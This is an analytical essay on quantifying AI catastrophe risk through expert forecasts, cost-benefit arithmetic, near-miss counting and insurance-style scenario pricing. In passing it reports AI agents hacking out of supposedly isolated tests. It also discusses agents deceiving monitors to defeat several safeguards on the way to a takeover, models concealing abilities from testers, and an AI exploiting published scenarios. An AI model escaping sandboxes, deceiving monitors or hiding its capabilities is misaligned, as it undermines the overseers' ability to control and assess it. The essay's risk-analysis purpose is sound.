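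The most careful recent figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey run from 19 May to 10 June. Panellists estimated how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

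| By the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert attributes about two thirds of the century's total risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow. Much of the dispute about AI's danger is therefore about how fast it will advance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world slowly, also disagree with those who warn of catastrophe about speed.

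Arguing does not seem to close the gap between people who are worried about AI and sceptics. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 of each. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much, though each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

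That is a difference of about 170 times. It is as if some shark scientists thought sharks killed two or three Australians a year and others thought they killed 400. Shark scientists disagree about nets but largely agree on the size of the risk, because they can all consult the same list of bites. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between AI experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

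The disagreement affects how only some dangers rank against the catastrophe. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' estimate is a yearly chance of about 1 in 64,000, and the worried group's is about 1 in 350. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, those chances mean about 12,500 and 2.3 million expected deaths a year. Both groups should rank the catastrophe above a harm that kills 1,000 people a year and below one that kills 5 million, but they should disagree about a harm that kills 100,000.

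A government that trusts both groups equally has to combine their numbers. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent. Multiplying them and taking the square root, another common method, gives about 1.5 per cent. The ordinary average suits expected losses, because a one-in-two chance that the worried group is right is itself a large danger. However, it makes the sceptics' number almost irrelevant. If they had said 0.001 per cent, the average would still be about 10, so the worried group in effect sets the policy. The weights ought to depend on who has been right before, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes. The panel was slow to foresee METR's results, which suggests that experts underestimate the pace of progress, but this is weak evidence of how often progress ends in disaster.

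### Whether vast stakes justify anything

If an imagined death toll is large enough, it will outweigh every ordinary harm at almost any probability. Suppose somebody claims that next year's chatbots have a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity. That comes to eight expected deaths among people alive today. Counting everyone who might otherwise be born, say a million billion people, raises the figure to a million, and a proposal to ban chatbots then beats nearly any other use of public money. Somebody could make the same claim about any invention without evidence.

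In *Dark Speculation*, a proposal for estimating the risks of advanced AI, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe the most naive kind of decision rule, in which a regulator assigns an infinite or enormous loss to a single imagined event and concludes that the risks of AI outweigh any benefit. They argue that a horrific scenario should not automatically lead to the most restrictive response, and that anyone who imagines the end of the world should also imagine what people would do to prevent it. The naive rule is a form of probability neglect because it ignores how likely the event is.

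One reply to the argument for banning AI over a tiny risk of extinction is that the same reasoning counts against the ban. A ban might also have a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity, by depriving it of the tool that would have stopped some future plague. Without evidence, the two fears cancel out, so supporters of a ban have to give a reason to believe that AI is the larger danger. The worried experts do offer reasons, such as the difficulty of checking what goals a system has learned.

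The catastrophe camp also denies that it relies on tiny probabilities. Its members give estimates of 10 per cent and more, and even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is more than a million times the one in a billion in the example. At those odds, the danger is serious even without counting future generations. This is a good answer, but it depends entirely on estimates that are not based on counts of past events.

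The best protection is to judge each rule by how much it would reduce the chance of disaster and how much it would cost. If a worldwide halt cost a trillion dollars a year and governments valued a life at 5 million dollars, the halt would have to save 200,000 expected lives a year to be worthwhile. It would do so by cutting the yearly chance of the 800-million-death disaster by 1 in 4,000. On the worried group's estimate, the halt would pay for itself by removing about a twelfth of the danger. On the sceptics' estimate, it would not pay for itself even if it removed all of the danger. Cheap measures, such as a duty to report incidents, can be worthwhile on both estimates. Enormous stakes can therefore justify expensive rules, but some rules would still cost too much.

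### Near misses and tests of ability

When a disaster is too rare to count, engineers count the events that could have led to one. AI systems have begun to produce such events. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. Maxwell reports that the company disclosed in July that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their systems had also carried out hacks.

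The yearly chance of disaster is roughly the number of near misses a year multiplied by the chance that each one turns into a disaster. Both numbers are known for sharks, and about 15 per cent of incidents worldwide are fatal. For AI, only the number of near misses is known, and only partly. If 19 near misses occur in a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly chance is about 2 per cent. If each has a 1 in a million chance, the yearly chance is about 1 in 50,000, which is close to the sceptics' figure.

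The rule of three can be applied to incidents as well as years, but it does not help much yet. None of the 19 cases became a catastrophe, which shows only that the chance per case is probably below 15 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a catastrophe, all similar to the ones that might go wrong. The count is also unreliable because it covers one company, which chose what to disclose, and nobody has published the number of tasks its agents completed without trouble. More cases next year could result from worse agents, more agents or more honest reporting, much as more drones produce more shark sightings.

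Near misses are more useful for showing which defences failed. Suppose that a takeover would require an agent to get past four safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If one problem, such as the agent's skill at deceiving monitors, tends to defeat the last three together, the chance could be closer to 1 in 100. Each incident is therefore worth studying to see whether the same problem defeated several safeguards. This makes Slovic's point that a small accident can be a signal more specific.

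Researchers can test a model's abilities before any accident happens, just as they can test an electric deterrent on sharks without the decades of records that a test of nets would need. Such tests work best as reassurance, because a model that cannot plan a biological attack cannot help anyone carry one out, whereas a model that can plan one may never do so. Carpenter and colleagues describe a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams playing attackers planned such an attack, and access to a language model made little difference. That was reassuring about the models of the time, but it is almost no evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026. Testers can also miss abilities that a system conceals. Maxwell writes that Anthropic, in its own safety report of August 2026, still judged the risk of catastrophe from AI doing research by itself to be low, but with less confidence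 than before.

A smaller AI disaster would provide a first event to count. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent, while the public said 35 per cent. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both think it as likely as not to come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Some forecasters thought such disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. That would require the smaller disasters to come first, which might not happen in a fast AI takeover.

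### Putting a price on imagined disasters

American terrorism insurance law already requires insurers to estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. One scenario describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specifies 100 pounds of TNT, the quantity of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, repeatedly and with many more scenarios. They are trying to overcome what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can. Jonathan Wiener similarly argues that people neglect rare catastrophes because nobody has experience of them.

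In their scheme, one team writes a detailed story of a disaster. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimates its yearly probability and its cost. An agency combines these estimates with the record of real events, publishes the result, and commissions the next story. The yearly loss to expect from a danger is its frequency (λ) multiplied by its average cost (ξ). An analyst who relies on experience alone will take an imagined danger into account only with some probability (π), and so underestimates the yearly loss by:

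(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose that an AI fault could bring down a power grid once in 200 years at a cost of 100 billion dollars, an expected loss of 500 million dollars a year. If the analyst has a one-in-five chance of thinking of it, the average estimate will be 100 million, or 400 million too low. The mathematics makes the scheme look better than anyone has shown it to be, because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' own estimate and assumes that their mistakes average out to zero.

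Frightening stories could inflate estimates of harm. Carpenter and colleagues model this problem with a "red line event", whose expected loss is large enough to make a regulator ban or delay AI. They take no position on whether warnings from researchers such as Yoshua Bengio are inflated.

In the worse of the two cases, the underwriters who estimate a scenario's probability are as alarmed as its writers. Suppose a regulator will delay AI if the average expected loss across the scenarios for one kind of risk exceeds 50 billion dollars a year. The first nine scenarios have expected losses of 10 billion each. The tenth is a 100-trillion-dollar catastrophe, which anxious underwriters give a 1 per cent chance each year. Its expected loss is a trillion dollars, which raises the average to 109 billion. If the estimate is inflated, this is a false alarm that a regulator who had never commissioned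 any scenarios would have avoided. Such mistakes are most likely early on, because the same scenario arriving after 99 others at 10 billion each would raise the average only to about 20 billion. But if the estimate is right, averaging it with 99 smaller risks would keep the average below the threshold despite a serious danger.

In the better case, the underwriters stay calm even though the writers are anxious. Because the underwriters work separately and have no stake in the story, they may give the catastrophe a chance of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. The expected loss is then $10 billion, the average does not change, and the regulator does nothing drastic. The most useful idea in the proposal is to separate the people who imagine disasters from the people who estimate how likely they are. This would also help with Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint about stories, since underwriters can point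 out that every added detail makes a scenario less likely.

However, the result depends on the model's doubtful assumption that underwriters' errors about probability shrink as the imagined calamity grows. The opposite seems more likely, because insurers have claims records for floods and cyberattacks but none for the loss of a tenth of humanity. Carpenter and colleagues also admit that writers may favour dramatic plots or ones that resemble recent events, which can reintroduce availability bias. Published scenarios could also teach attackers, or an AI system trying to act in ways its overseers had not thought of, which is a reason to keep some of them private.

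Underwriters and forecasters could at least earn some trust by making predictions that can be checked soon. Americans reported nearly 21 billion dollars in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects 25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly and 31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI's next figures will show whose forecasts were closest. Skill at predicting fraud may not carry over to predicting an AI takeover, but these results would give a regulator a better basis for weighting the experts than how alarmed each one is.
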